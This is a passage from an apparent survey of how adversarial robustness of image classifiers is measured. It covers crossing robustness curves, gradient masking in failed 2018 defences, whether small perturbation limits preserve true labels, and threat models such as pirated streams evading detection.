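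Scionis and colleagues avoid choosing ε by ranking each defence by how far its curve falls below the highest robust accuracy that any defence in the comparison reaches at each ε. Measured as an area, this gap is 1.4 for both A and B, so they tie again. A reader can't learn from any such score that A has five fragile images and B has none.

Testing at several limits helps but doesn't remove the problem. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) proves that, for any two sets of limits with no member in common, one can construct data and two classifiers so that one classifier is more robust at every limit in the first set and the other at every limit in the second. Plotting the whole curve is safer, and researchers have long done so. Biggio and colleagues plotted one for their PDF classifiers, and *Adversarial Robustness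 Curves* (Göpfert, 2019) proposed such plots as a general replacement for measurements at a single limit.

### Real curves that cross

If any defence lowers accuracy on unaltered images but raises it under attack, its curve of accuracy against perturbation size crosses the undefended classifier's curve. In the RobustBench figures for CIFAR-10, the ordinary network is more accurate than the one from Mądry and colleagues on unaltered images, but less accurate when an attack may change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

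Defended classifiers also cross one another. Risse and colleagues attacked five small CIFAR-10 networks, of the same design but with different training, using PGD. These are the robust accuracies:

| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Large margins plus adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
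| Large margins in L1 and L∞ together | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training is the best of the four defences at a limit of 1/255 and the worst at 8/255. Papers on CIFAR-10 commonly use limits across this range.

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) reports a crossing between two forms of adversarial training. TRADES is more accurate than the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues at ε = 0.05 (about 13/255) but less accurate at ε = 0.15 (about 38/255). Both limits are well above the usual 8/255, and Bouniot and colleagues judged that people could no longer recognise CIFAR-10 pictures altered by more than 30/255, so this crossing probably matters less than the ones in the table.

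Dong and colleagues' other measurements show two curves crossing at smaller limits. The paper lists each defence's median distance and its accuracy at 8/255 (about 0.031). Against an iterative attack that closely resembles PGD, a defence that averages its answers over random noise has a median of 0.018 and an accuracy of 23.5%. A network with certified training, which comes with a proof of some robustness, has a median of 0.016 and an accuracy of 34.3%. The two measures rank these defences in opposite orders, as they do A and B, so the curves must cross somewhere between 0.016 and 0.031.

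Some of this may come from the attacks, because an attack that works badly on one defence at large limits can make two estimated curves cross when the true ones don't. Still, reordering is common. When Scionis and colleagues changed ε from its reference value for the RobustBench defences, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the L2 ranking, and all ten ImageNet defences moved by at least two in the L∞ ranking.

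Reporting results for only one limit also rewards training for that limit. A defence can score well by moving the classifier's boundaries just past ε, which helps very little against a slightly larger change. Risse and colleagues found bends in some of their curves at about the limit used in training, much like the drop that Mądry and colleagues saw on MNIST. Risse and colleagues also checked 22 robustness papers from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020, and found that 12 had results for only one limit.

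### How many runs a curve takes

*Adversarial Pruning* (2024) notes that one run of a minimum-distance attack is enough to plot the whole curve of accuracy against ε, because the researcher only has to sort the distances and count how many exceed each ε. A fixed-limit attack shows only whether it succeeds on each image at one ε, so the researcher must run it again for every other ε.

Carlini and colleagues, in their 2019 guide to evaluation, suggest a shortcut: searching for each image's smallest successful limit by repeated halving. If that limit is from 1 to 16 steps of 1/255, four runs find it. The first run uses a limit of 8, and the second uses 4 or 12 depending on the result. The search relies on an attack that succeeds at one limit also succeeding at every larger one, which is true of exact solutions but may not be true of a poor attack.

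Minimum-distance attacks can match a fixed-limit attack at a single ε, sometimes with fewer passes through the network, even though they must also locate the boundary. Scionis and colleagues compared minimum-distance attacks with AutoAttack on 13 defences that they had not used in choosing their attacks. In L2, a group of minimum-distance attacks with 4,000 passes matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13, although AutoAttack used up to 7,566. In L∞, the minimum-distance attacks matched or beat AutoAttack on at most 10.

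### Confidence and transfer to other classifiers

A minimum-distance attack stops as soon as the classifier's answer changes, so its images lie just past the decision boundary, where the original and new labels have nearly equal scores. A fixed-limit attack keeps changing the image until it reaches the limit, and the classifier often ends up confident in the wrong answer.

This matters when an attacker makes images using one classifier and uses them against another. The four-pixel classifier has weights (2, −1, 1, −2), and an L∞ change of 0.05 lowers the starting image's score from 0.3 to the boundary at zero. Suppose the target classifier has slightly different weights, (1.8, −1, 1.2, −1.6), and gives the same starting image a score of 0.48. The same change lowers the target's score by 0.28, to 0.20, so the target still classifies the image as "A". A fixed-limit attacker who is allowed a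 change of 0.1 lowers the original classifier's score to −0.3 and the target's to −0.08, so both classify the image as "B".

*Wild Patterns* calls it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed, and traces it to the subject's history. Szegedy and colleagues looked for small changes because they were studying what networks learn and are sensitive to. Someone attacking a spam filter has no reason to stop at the decision boundary if a larger change is just as acceptable. The review recommends minimum-distance attacks for measuring sensitivity and maximum-confidence attacks for assessing security, partly because confident mistakes transfer better to other models.

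It also argues that minimally perturbed examples can only support guarantees about an average perturbation, while a curve from fixed-limit attacks describes the worst case at each ε. This is true when a paper reports only the average distance. But the full list of distances gives the same curve, so it is just as informative when the attacker has complete knowledge of the classifier. The objection is stronger when the attacker must rely on transfer or get past a second check.

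The same review describes a robot vision system with such a check. The robot recognised 28 kinds of object, and its defence rejected any picture whose internal features were far from those of the training pictures. The defence worked against small perturbations, but larger ones made a picture's features indistinguishable from those of the attacker's target class, even though the picture looked nothing like that class. An attack that stopped as soon as the system's answer changed would have made the defence look better than it was.

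Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, evaded a detector in a similar way. The detector measured how an image's internal features were spaced relative to those of other images, and had recognised altered images from earlier attacks. Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector and altered images so that the underlying CIFAR-10 classifier would misclassify them with high confidence. Within an L∞ limit of 0.015, the classifier's accuracy fell to 2%, and the detector passed 97% of the altered images as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered ones.

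Transferred attacks are still much weaker than direct ones. In Dong and colleagues' tests at 8/255, pictures made against the TRADES network left an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 70.3% accuracy, while the same attack run directly on the ordinary network left it with 0.0%. High confidence on the first classifier doesn't guarantee transfer, because an attack can exploit details that only that classifier has. Dong and colleagues suspect this happens on ImageNet, where the pictures have many more pixel values.

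### Using an unlimited attack to test the attack

An unlimited attack should succeed on every image, and Cinà and colleagues used this fact to catch a faulty implementation. Carlini and colleagues recommend the same check for anyone testing a defence. If the attack fails on some images, the researcher has made a mistake in applying it or the defence has disrupted its search, and its results at small limits deserve no trust. (A classifier that gives every image the same answer is the one exception.)

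Passing the misclassification test proves much less. The Boundary Attack begins with an image that the classifier already labels differently, so it passes before it moves any closer to the original image.

Robustness has similar ceilings at finite distances. For example, an L∞ limit of 0.5 allows every image to be turned into the same grey. On MNIST, the median L2 distance from a digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9, so Carlini and colleagues call a claim of robustness beyond that distance infeasible.

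The usual reason for an attack to fall short is gradient masking, meaning that the classifier's gradient gives the attacker no useful direction even though successful perturbations exist. Defensive distillation, whose gradients rounded to zero, was an early case. Athalye and colleagues list five signs of it:

- a one-step attack does better than an iterative one;
- an attack without access to the network does better than one with full access;
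- an unlimited attack succeeds less than 100% of the time;
- random sampling within the limit finds mistakes that gradient attacks miss;
- a larger limit doesn't raise the success rate.

All five are contradictions in which a stronger attacker does worse than a weaker one. An attacker with full access can do everything that one without it can, and a larger limit allows every perturbation that a smaller one allows, so the stronger attacker can do worse only if its search has failed.

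### The failed defences of 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, that claimed robustness against attackers with full knowledge but offered no proof. Seven relied on gradient masking. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly, within the limits the papers had set. One of the six was the detector described above, whose inventors had said they did not intend it as a defence.

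The unlimited-attack check would have flagged that detector. Its original evaluation included a version of the Carlini and Wagner attack that also tried to evade detection, and this attack succeeded on 0% of images even with no limit on distance. The detector compares an image with its nearest neighbours, which change as the attack alters the image, so the gradient kept pointing in the wrong direction.

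The same check exposed Defense-GAN, which replaces each MNIST digit with the closest picture that a separate image-generating network can produce, and classifies that picture instead. In the original paper, a Carlini and Wagner attack with no limit on the size of the change succeeded only 30% of the time against the weakest version and under 5% against the strongest. Athalye and colleagues concluded that the gradient broke down in the long search for the closest picture. Their own attack lowered accuracy to 55%, and Defense-GAN is the one defence they count as partly defeated.

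The tests of thermometer encoding showed a different sign that the attack was too weak. This defense turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so with ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Small changes to a pixel usually leave the row the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The inventors reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against an attacker with full access, but pictures transferred from another network lowered it to 67%. An attacker with full access could have used those pictures too, so 80% was not the worst-case accuracy. Athalye and colleagues ran the network normally but computed the gradient as if each sudden step in the encoding were a smooth ramp. This lowered accuracy to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

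Three other defences ended up with even lower accuracy. The accuracies are for the limits in the original papers.

| Defence | Why the gradient misleads | Original accuracy | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input transformations such as JPEG compression (ImageNet) | steps without a usable slope, some of them random | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | each gradient reflects one random choice | 32.8% | 0.0% |
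| PixelDefend, which moves the image towards more typical ones (CIFAR-10) | a very long chain of computations | 46% | 9% |

The attackers handled randomness by averaging the gradient over many random choices. For steps without a usable gradient, they substituted the gradient of a similar smooth function.

Athalye and colleagues could not weaken the claims of the two remaining papers. Both used adversarial training. One was by Mądry and colleagues, who had already checked their network for all of these signs.

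The signs are helpful but not conclusive, and a failed gradient-free attack can also mislead. In Dong and colleagues' comparison, the noisy defence kept 79.7% accuracy under a gradient-free attack but only 23.5% under a gradient attack that averaged over the noise. For another defence, which combines several networks, an attack using only the network's scores was stronger, leaving 2.4% accuracy compared with 12.2% for the gradient attack. The second of the five signs therefore indicates that the gradient attack had fallen short.

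### What to report

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) lists incompatible measures of success as one reason published attacks are hard to compare, since some papers report a success rate at a fixed limit and others a median distance. For attacks without a limit, Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the distance instead of the success rate. The success rate should be 100% for every classifier, including A and B, so only the distances distinguish them. Researchers who need a success rate can set and state a distance threshold, then count every altered image beyond it as a failure.

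They consider the mean or median distance the most useful single number, but think a plot of accuracy against distance is more useful. Its horizontal axis should continue until accuracy reaches zero, which for A and B means at least 9/255. If a researcher uses several attacks, the plot should use the most successful attack on each image. Otherwise one defence can appear stronger against one attack and weaker against another, and a reader can't tell which would better withstand an attacker who tries both.

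## Whether a small distance keeps the true label

Curves of accuracy against distance and scores at a fixed limit both count a changed answer as a mistake, but it is a mistake only if the picture still shows the same thing. The limit is too large if some perturbation within it changes the true label, because correct answers are then counted as mistakes. The limit is too small if it excludes harmless changes, because a classifier can then pass the test but fail on pictures that people find easy. The usual MNIST limit of 0.3 is too large for some changes and too small for others.

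### Limits that no classifier can meet

Some limits are so large that no classifier could do well under them, whatever people see in the altered pictures. An L∞ limit of 0.5 is one example, because it lets an attacker turn every picture the same grey.

A similar argument works for smaller limits and needs only two pictures. Suppose x and z have different labels and are at most 2ε apart. The picture halfway between them, (x + z)/2, is then within ε of both, and its values are averages, so they stay between 0 and 1. The attacker may submit this picture in place of either one. The classifier gives it only one label, so it must be wrong for x or for z. In L∞, no two pictures are more than 1 apart, so at a limit of 0.5 no classifier can be robust on any two pictures with different labels. In L2, the closest 4 and 9 that Goodfellow found are 2.83 apart, so no classifier can be robust on both at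 a limit of 1.42.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far apart pictures with different labels are in real data sets. They found the L∞ distance from each training picture to the nearest training picture with a different label, and did the same for each test picture. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet uses only some of the ImageNet classes. The last column gives half of the smaller distance, which is the limit at which the first conflict appears.

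| Data set | Limit listed by Yang and colleagues | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from test to training set | Limit at the first conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 (27/255) |
| SVHN | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 (12/255) |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 (23/255) |

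All the listed limits are low enough, and so is the more common MNIST limit of 0.3. A limit of 0.4, which some MNIST defences are claimed to withstand, is too high because at least one pair of training images showing different digits then has an image within the limit of both.

A few pictures appear twice in a dataset with different labels, so they conflict at any limit, however small. Yang and colleagues set aside one such picture in SVHN and found three such pairs in Restricted ImageNet. *OCCAM* (2024) reports 3 duplicates with conflicting labels among 20,000 CIFAR-100 pictures, 8 among 40,000 from ImageNet and none in CIFAR-10. These cases are too rare to affect a score noticeably.

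Yang and colleagues also prove that a classifier can be both accurate and robust if the classes are separated. Suppose any two pictures from different classes are at least 2r apart, and the classifier assigns each picture to the class with the nearest member. If an attacker moves a picture of a frog by less than r, the result is less than r from the frog class. It is also more than r from every other class, since otherwise the original would have been less than 2r from that class. The classifier therefore still labels it "frog". Yang and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness don't inherently conflict, and that robust networks lose accuracy because of current training methods.

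The classifier in this proof depends on every picture in each class, but a training set contains only a sample. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only the collected pictures, not the whole classes. This limitation matters even more for whether a small distance keeps the true label, because an attacker can use pictures that nobody has collected.

Whether a limit preserves the true label also depends on the norm. Changing every pixel of an MNIST digit by 0.3, the usual L∞ limit, gives a perturbation with an L2 length of 8.4. The median L2 distance from a digit to the nearest one with another label is below 9. An L2 limit that allows every change within the usual L∞ limit is therefore almost large enough to let an attack replace a typical digit with one from the data set that has a different label.

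### Turning one digit into another within the limit

Tramèr and colleagues tested the assumption with an automated method that looks for small perturbations that make people see a different digit. If the classifier keeps its old answer on such a picture, they call the picture an invariance adversarial example, because the classifier has failed to react to a change that matters.

1. Take a test digit, say an 8, and all the training digits with other labels.
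2. Rotate and shift those training digits slightly, which does not change what they show, and pick the version closest to the 8.
3. Change the 8 to look more like that picture, within the limit.

For L0, the method also sorts the differing pixels into clusters and tries changing only some of the clusters. This can turn the 8 into a 3 without copying every detail of the other 3. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

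Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. The labellers all agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on the other two. In the table, a label counts as changed if at least 70% agreed on a new one.

| Attack | Digits whose label people changed |
|---|---|
| L0, automated (about 26 pixels on average) | 55% |
| L∞, ε = 0.3, automated | 21% |
| L∞, ε = 0.3, by hand | 26% |
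| L∞, ε = 0.4, automated | 37% |
| L∞, ε = 0.4, by hand | 88% |

At a distance of 0.4, the person using the editor succeeded more than twice as often as the automated method, so its success rates are only lower bounds on how often an attack can succeed.

These shares limit what a perfect classifier could score. When a perturbation turns an 8 into a 3, a perfect classifier labels it "3", and the usual scoring rule counts that as an error. At ε = 0.3 this can happen to at least a fifth of the digits, so a perfect classifier's robust accuracy is at most about 79%. The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained scored 89.3% at the same limit. The 79% figure is a rough estimate from a sample of 100 digits, but the network apparently outscores a perfect classifier because it keeps the original label on some images whose true label has changed. At ε = 0.4, the handmade digits put a perfect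 classifier's maximum score near 12%.

A proof of robustness doesn't ensure that a changed image keeps its true label. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network with a proof that its robust accuracy at ε = 0.4 was at least 87%. On their 100 automated pictures at that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On the handmade pictures it agreed with people on 12%, about as often as guessing would. The proof is mathematically correct, but it guarantees only that the network's answer stays the same, and people's answers had changed for many of the pictures.

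Defended networks did worse than an ordinary one on these pictures. Among the pictures that people had relabelled, the ordinary network agreed with the new label on 33% at ε = 0.3, and the network from Mądry and colleagues agreed on none. At ε = 0.4 they agreed on 51% and 16%, although that limit exceeds the one the defended network was trained for. Agreement was higher at 0.4 because larger changes are more likely to alter any network's answer. When Tramèr and colleagues trained networks with limits from 0 to 0.4, agreement with people fell as the training limit rose, and even networks trained for limits below 0.1 did worse than the ordinary one.

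### How a network can be too robust

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper by the same five researchers, describes a simple way to make a classifier too robust. The classifier first turns every pixel above 0.5 white and every other pixel black. Most MNIST pixels are already close to 0 or 1, so an attacker must change one by almost 0.5 to flip it, which makes the classifier highly robust in L∞. But an attacker could draw the missing strokes of a 4 onto a 1 in a grey just below 0.5. A person would see a 4, but the first step would erase the new strokes and leave a 1.

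The standard test can miss this kind of fault. Jacobsen and colleagues built an artificial problem with 500 coordinates, in which points at a distance of 1 from the centre belong to one class and points at a distance of 1.3 belong to the other. Their classifier ignored ten coordinates and still classified nearly every ordinary test point correctly. An attacker can take a point from the inner class and increase only the ignored coordinates until it belongs to the outer class, and the classifier's answer won't change. Standard attacks on the inner class found nothing wrong because they detect only changes in the answer.

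A network can ignore changes that matter and still classify 99% of ordinary test digits correctly. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to the centring and straightening of MNIST digits, which makes some features predict the label much better than they would in a less tidy data set. For example, the number of pixels above 0.5 is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, even under perturbations of 0.4, though it presumably reveals little about whether an arbitrary drawing is an 8.

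In their mathematical version, the sign of the first number in a list determines the true label, and that number is always +0.5 or −0.5. The second number is +1 or −1 and is almost unrelated to the label in general, but in the tidied data set it has the same sign as the first number 99% of the time. A classifier that uses only the second number has 99% robust accuracy at an L∞ limit of 0.99. Only changes smaller than 0.5 are sure to preserve the true label, so at 0.99 the attacker can reverse it without changing the classifier's output.

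Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits makes such shortcuts less reliable. When Tramèr and colleagues added these digits, they found it harder to train networks that were robust at large limits, and the networks agreed with people more often. Networks trained for large limits still agreed with people less often than the ordinary network did.

There is less evidence for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues show an ImageNet picture in which a perturbation of L2 length 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length is imperceptible. They also cite work in which an L∞ change of 16/255 made a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, which is a valid ImageNet class, and other work in which L∞ changes of 32/255 blended one CIFAR-10 class into another. Both L∞ figures are four times the usual limits for those data sets.

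### Why a distance that matches human labels is hard to build

The pineapple and the noise have the same L2 length, so no L2 limit separates them, but a different measure of distance might. Under a perfect measure, every picture would be closer to all pictures with the same label than to any picture with a different one. Tramèr and colleagues call such a distance aligned with the oracle, and prove that it would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier.

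An aligned distance can easily be turned into a perfect classifier. Store one labelled picture of each class, and give any new picture the label of the nearest stored one. If the new picture shows a cat, the stored cat must be nearer than the stored dog, frog or ship, so the label is always right. Conversely, a perfect classifier can easily be turned into an aligned distance by assigning 0 to two pictures with the same label and 1 to two with different labels.

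With any other distance, choosing ε involves a compromise. Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the true label of x. A limit smaller than ε*(x) leaves out some larger harmless changes, and a classifier that passes may still fail on those. If the limit is larger than ε*(x), it includes a picture with a different true label, which a classifier that passes must get wrong.

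The lemma, though, is about aligned distances, which must put every photograph of a cat closer to all other cats than to any dog, however different the cats look. A size limit only has to ensure that pictures within ε of the starting image share its label, and any distance can do that if ε is small enough. So the lemma rules out a limit that includes all harmless changes and nothing else, but it doesn't rule out a smaller limit that includes only some of the harmless changes and no others.

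### Harmless changes far outside the limit

When a white vertical stroke, two pixels wide and 20 pixels tall, moves one pixel to the right on a black background, 20 pixels turn from white to black and 20 others from black to white. The perturbation has size 40 in L0, √40 ≈ 6.3 in L2, and 1, the maximum possible, in L∞. In L2, the shifted stroke is more than twice as far from the original as Goodfellow's 4 is from his 9.

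In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) measured the same effect in two CIFAR-10 pictures that other researchers had rotated and shifted slightly. A network classified the rotated dog as a cat and the rotated horse as a truck, though both still look like the originals. At least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed in each picture. The L2 distances were at least 15.83, out of a possible 55.43, and the L∞ distances were at least 0.87.

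Training within an L∞ limit gives little protection against such changes. Jordan and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 7.5 degrees and shifts of up to 3.2 pixels on CIFAR-10. These lowered an ordinary network's accuracy from 92.4% to 56.0%, and that of a network trained with PGD at 8/255 from 81.3% to 58.9%. They also tried a more flexible attack, letting each pixel take its value from a point up to 1.6 pixels away, which left the ordinary network with 1.8% accuracy and the PGD-trained one with 14.0%. Training on this attack raised accuracy against it to 23.9%, but accuracy against ordinary L∞ perturbations was only 0.4%.

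A large distance doesn't prove that a change is harmless. A shift of 1.6 pixels is large in a picture 32 pixels wide if neighbouring pixels move in different directions. Jordan and colleagues used a penalty to keep the movements smooth.

### What people see at the same distance

Sharif and colleagues also tested the opposite failure by showing people different perturbations of equal or similar size. They recruited 399 people online and split them into groups. Some saw unaltered pictures, others saw adversarial examples meant to look normal, and the rest saw perturbations designed to mislead people as well as the network. Each person labelled 25 pictures, choosing from ten classes.

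For L0, they used 75 MNIST digits. A member of the team edited the digits by hand to mislead people, changing 4.5% of the pixels on average, or about 35, while an automated attack on the network changed 4.9%. For L2 and L∞, they used 100 CIFAR-10 pictures and the structural similarity index (SSIM). SSIM runs from −1 to 1 and is higher for pictures that look more alike. At each distance, they produced one version with a high SSIM and another with a low one.

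| Norm and size | Unaltered | Meant to look normal | Meant to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, about 4.5–5% of pixels (MNIST) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, 6 (CIFAR-10) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, 0.1 (CIFAR-10) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The figures are the average shares of pictures that people labelled correctly. The size of a change alone doesn't determine what people see. The L0 result is the strongest, because people mislabelled nearly every edited digit and were about as confident as they were with the unaltered ones. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack had to change 33 pixels on average to reach the hardest wrong class, so an L0 limit loose enough to allow those attacks also allows edits that turn a digit into a different one.

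The CIFAR-10 results are harder to interpret. People had to choose one of the ten classes, so a wrong answer may mean that the picture had become unrecognisable, not that it now showed something else. Their average confidence fell to about 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, from 4.3 or more for unaltered pictures. The changes were also large. The L∞ change of 0.1 is about three times the usual limit of 8/255, and the L2 length of 6 is more than three times 1.74, the greatest length possible within that limit. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that lower limits may prevent attacks from misleading people, but may also rule out adversarial examples that fool only the network.

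### Perceptual distances

Measures designed to match human vision seem a natural replacement for Lp norms. Besides SSIM, Jordan and colleagues used LPIPS, which feeds both pictures to a network trained on photographs and compares the network's internal features. They attacked a CIFAR-10 network they had trained against a combination of pixel changes and small movements. The table gives some of their results, with LPIPS multiplied by 1,000 and 1 − SSIM by 100. Smaller values mean more similar pictures.

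| Largest pixel change | Largest movement (pixels) | Accuracy | LPIPS | 1 − SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0 | 36.1% | 2.83 | 1.79 |
| 0 | 1.6 | 24.3% | 5.00 | 3.63 |
| 8/255 | 0.4 | 22.8% | 2.63 | 1.56 |
| 8/255 | 1.6 | 9.7% | 4.13 | 2.75 |

Allowing movements of up to 0.4 pixels made the attack much stronger than it was with pixel changes alone, and the results were closer to the originals by both measures. An L∞ limit on pixel changes therefore excludes some attacks that are less visible, by these measures, than the ones it allows.

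Jordan and colleagues didn't check these ratings with people in this experiment, and both measures can mislead. The slightly rotated horse had an SSIM score of only 0.36. Sharif and colleagues found a score of 0.89 for pictures of two different animals, and 0.95 for a portrait of the actor Daniel Craig and a copy with his face replaced by Judi Dench's. Adding noise to the original portrait left the person the same but gave a lower score, 0.87. A limit on SSIM that allowed the noise would therefore also allow the different face. LPIPS is computed with a neural network, so an attacker who minimises it could in principle exploit that network's mistakes.

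*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) compared several measures of image change with the point at which people just notice a difference. Pixel norms, SSIM, norms of a network's internal features and the earth mover's distance, which measures how much brightness has to move and how far, all failed to match people's judgments. The L3 norm came closest, but its results still varied a lot. These findings matter most when changes need to stay invisible. A measure that is bad at predicting what people notice could still be good enough to keep an 8 from turning into a 3.

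Combining measures doesn't automatically help either. Sharif and colleagues point out that requiring a picture to pass two tests excludes every harmless change that either test excludes, while requiring it to pass only one of them allows every harmful change that either test allows. They suggest setting a different limit for each picture, which would need either a reliable automated method or a person to check every picture. Attacks designed to preserve content, such as rotations or new textures, don't rely on a single distance.

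### The usual limits and the tests on people

The usual limits seem to come from habit more than measurement. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* attacked MNIST networks with ε = 0.25 in 2014. Mądry and colleagues used 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 in 2017, and Jordan and colleagues called both typical in 2019. RobustBench uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Practice still varied, and Yang and colleagues list 0.1 for MNIST and 0.005, just over 1/255, for Restricted ImageNet. Goodfellow's rule is that ε should be as large as possible while the class stays the same. The votes that Tramèr and colleagues collected show that 0.3 is too large for MNIST by that rule.

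The assumption that a small change keeps the true label probably fails for some CIFAR-10 pictures at a limit of 8/255 too. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, people misclassified many of the altered pictures that the best network got wrong. The share of pictures that people would misclassify across the whole test set must be smaller, since this sample included only the network's failures.

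ImageNet labels can be doubtful before anyone alters a picture. *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) showed people adversarial versions of ImageNet photographs together with the network's labels, which counted as errors under the data set. For 22% of those labels, at least four out of five people agreed that the label was right. In one example, the attack directed the network to a red cross in the picture, and the network output "ambulance". The perturbation need not have changed what the photographs showed, because many photographs contain several things that could justify a label and the data set records only one. An attack can therefore count as a success when it moves the classifier from one acceptable label to another.

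People are also easier to mislead when they have less time to look. Carlini and colleagues mention an experiment in which some adversarial examples fooled people who saw them for a limited time, though Sharif and colleagues note that the perturbations were larger than is common. A judge's answer thus depends partly on viewing conditions, which the idealised oracle leaves out.

### A bound that applies to people too

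Dai and Gifford (2021) prove in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* that no way of dividing all possible images into classes can be robust to every small change. Their result covers images of n by n pixels with h values per pixel and finitely many brightness levels. It applies to any non-empty class that contains at most half of all possible images. Only one class can contain more than half, so the result covers every non-empty class except possibly one.

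For any such class and any number c > 0, the share of its images that keep their label under every change of at most

2 + c·n·√h

values is less than 2e^(−2c²). With c = 1.5, that share is about 2%. A second theorem gives a bound for L2 that depends on the number of brightness levels. The table applies both to common picture sizes with 256 levels, and gives the size of change that is enough to relabel about 98% of the images in a class.

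| Picture | Values to change | Share of all values | L2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 28 by 28, grey | 44 | 5.6% | 3.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 by 32, colour | 85 | 2.8% | 3.4 |
| ImageNet, 224 by 224, colour | 583 | 0.4% | 6.0 |

The proof treats images as points in a network, with a link between any two that differ in exactly one value. In this network, any set containing at most half of the points has a large border compared with its interior. Suppose many images in a class were further than 2 + c·n·√h links from every other class. All the images within that distance of them would then also have to belong to the class, which is impossible because there are more of those images than the class contains.

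The bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor, because a classifier that adds up all the values and answers "bright" or "dark" comes close to it. The total for a random picture is typically n·√h away from the midpoint, up to a constant factor, so the attacker usually has to change about that many values to change the answer.

Dai and Gifford apply the result to people by imagining someone in a room with a screen. The person labels each picture or leaves it unlabelled, and a computer repeats the earlier answer if a picture comes up again. If the person leaves static unlabelled, the labelled pictures make up less than half of all images, so the theorem implies that most of them are a small change away from an unlabelled picture. Dai and Gifford compare this to line drawings, where a few pixels determine what people see. For example, a few thin lines can add a parachute to a photograph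 or to random noise. A classifier that matched human labels would have to respond to these changes, so it shouldn't be robust to all small perturbations.

"Most images" in the bound means most of the possible images in a class, and clear photographs are a negligible part of those. Most pictures that people could label are presumably so noisy that people can only just make something out. The bound therefore doesn't imply that most photographs are a few pixels away from losing their meaning, and it is consistent with Yang and colleagues' separated data sets.

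The theorem doesn't explain the fragility of neural networks either. Carlini and Wagner altered an undefended CIFAR-10 network's answers with changes to the images whose L2 length averaged 0.17, a twentieth of the bound in the table. The theorem also doesn't rule out perfect robustness at the usual L∞ limits, such as 8/255, because as p grows, the bound for Lp approaches 1, the largest change a pixel can undergo.

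A bound for realistic pictures has to take into account where they lie. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018), from the University of Maryland, assumes that the pictures in a class follow a probability distribution whose density never exceeds U. A picture drawn from the class is then either misclassified already or within an L2 distance ε of a picture that the classifier labels differently, with a probability of at least

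1 − U·e^(−πε²)/(2π).

If the class is spread evenly over all possible images, U is 1, and the probability is over 99% at ε = 1. But if the class fills only one part in 10^100 of the space, U is at least 10^100, and the formula guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 8.5. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* concludes that classifiers are vulnerable mainly because of how the data is distributed, rather than because of the number of pixels.

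## Restricting the attacker by content instead of distance

The usual MNIST limit allows some changes that turn an 8 into a 3, yet it rules out shifting an 8 one pixel to the right. Replacing the pixel limit with a rule about what the submitted picture must show would avoid both problems, given a reliable judge to apply it. An attacker could change every pixel in a picture of a cat but couldn't replace the cat with a dog.

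### Five sets of allowed inputs

Gilmer and colleagues define five sets of inputs that an attacker might be allowed to submit, and they look for a real system to which each set applies.

| Allowed inputs | Example | What rules out a wholesale replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change to a given image | no convincing case as of 2018 | a person comparing the two pictures would notice |
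| Content-preserving change to a given image | a pirated broadcast of a boxing match | the audience wants to see that match |
| Non-suspicious input | a disguise worn past cameras and guards | the banned person has to get in without alarming anyone |
| Content-constrained input | spam | a message without the advertisement sells nothing |
| Unconstrained input | a stolen phone with face recognition | nothing limits the input, but only a forbidden output counts as success |

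A pirate might stream a pay-per-view boxing match to people who haven't paid, while a statistical model compares streams with the original so that the owner can shut copies down. The pirate can crop the picture, put a wide border around it or film a television screen. Viewers notice these changes but don't mind, because they want the pirate to succeed. The same restriction on content applies to someone who wants to get an intimate picture of a particular person past a social network's filter. The altered picture must still clearly show that person, but the people who see it are neither helping the attacker nor watching out for attacks.

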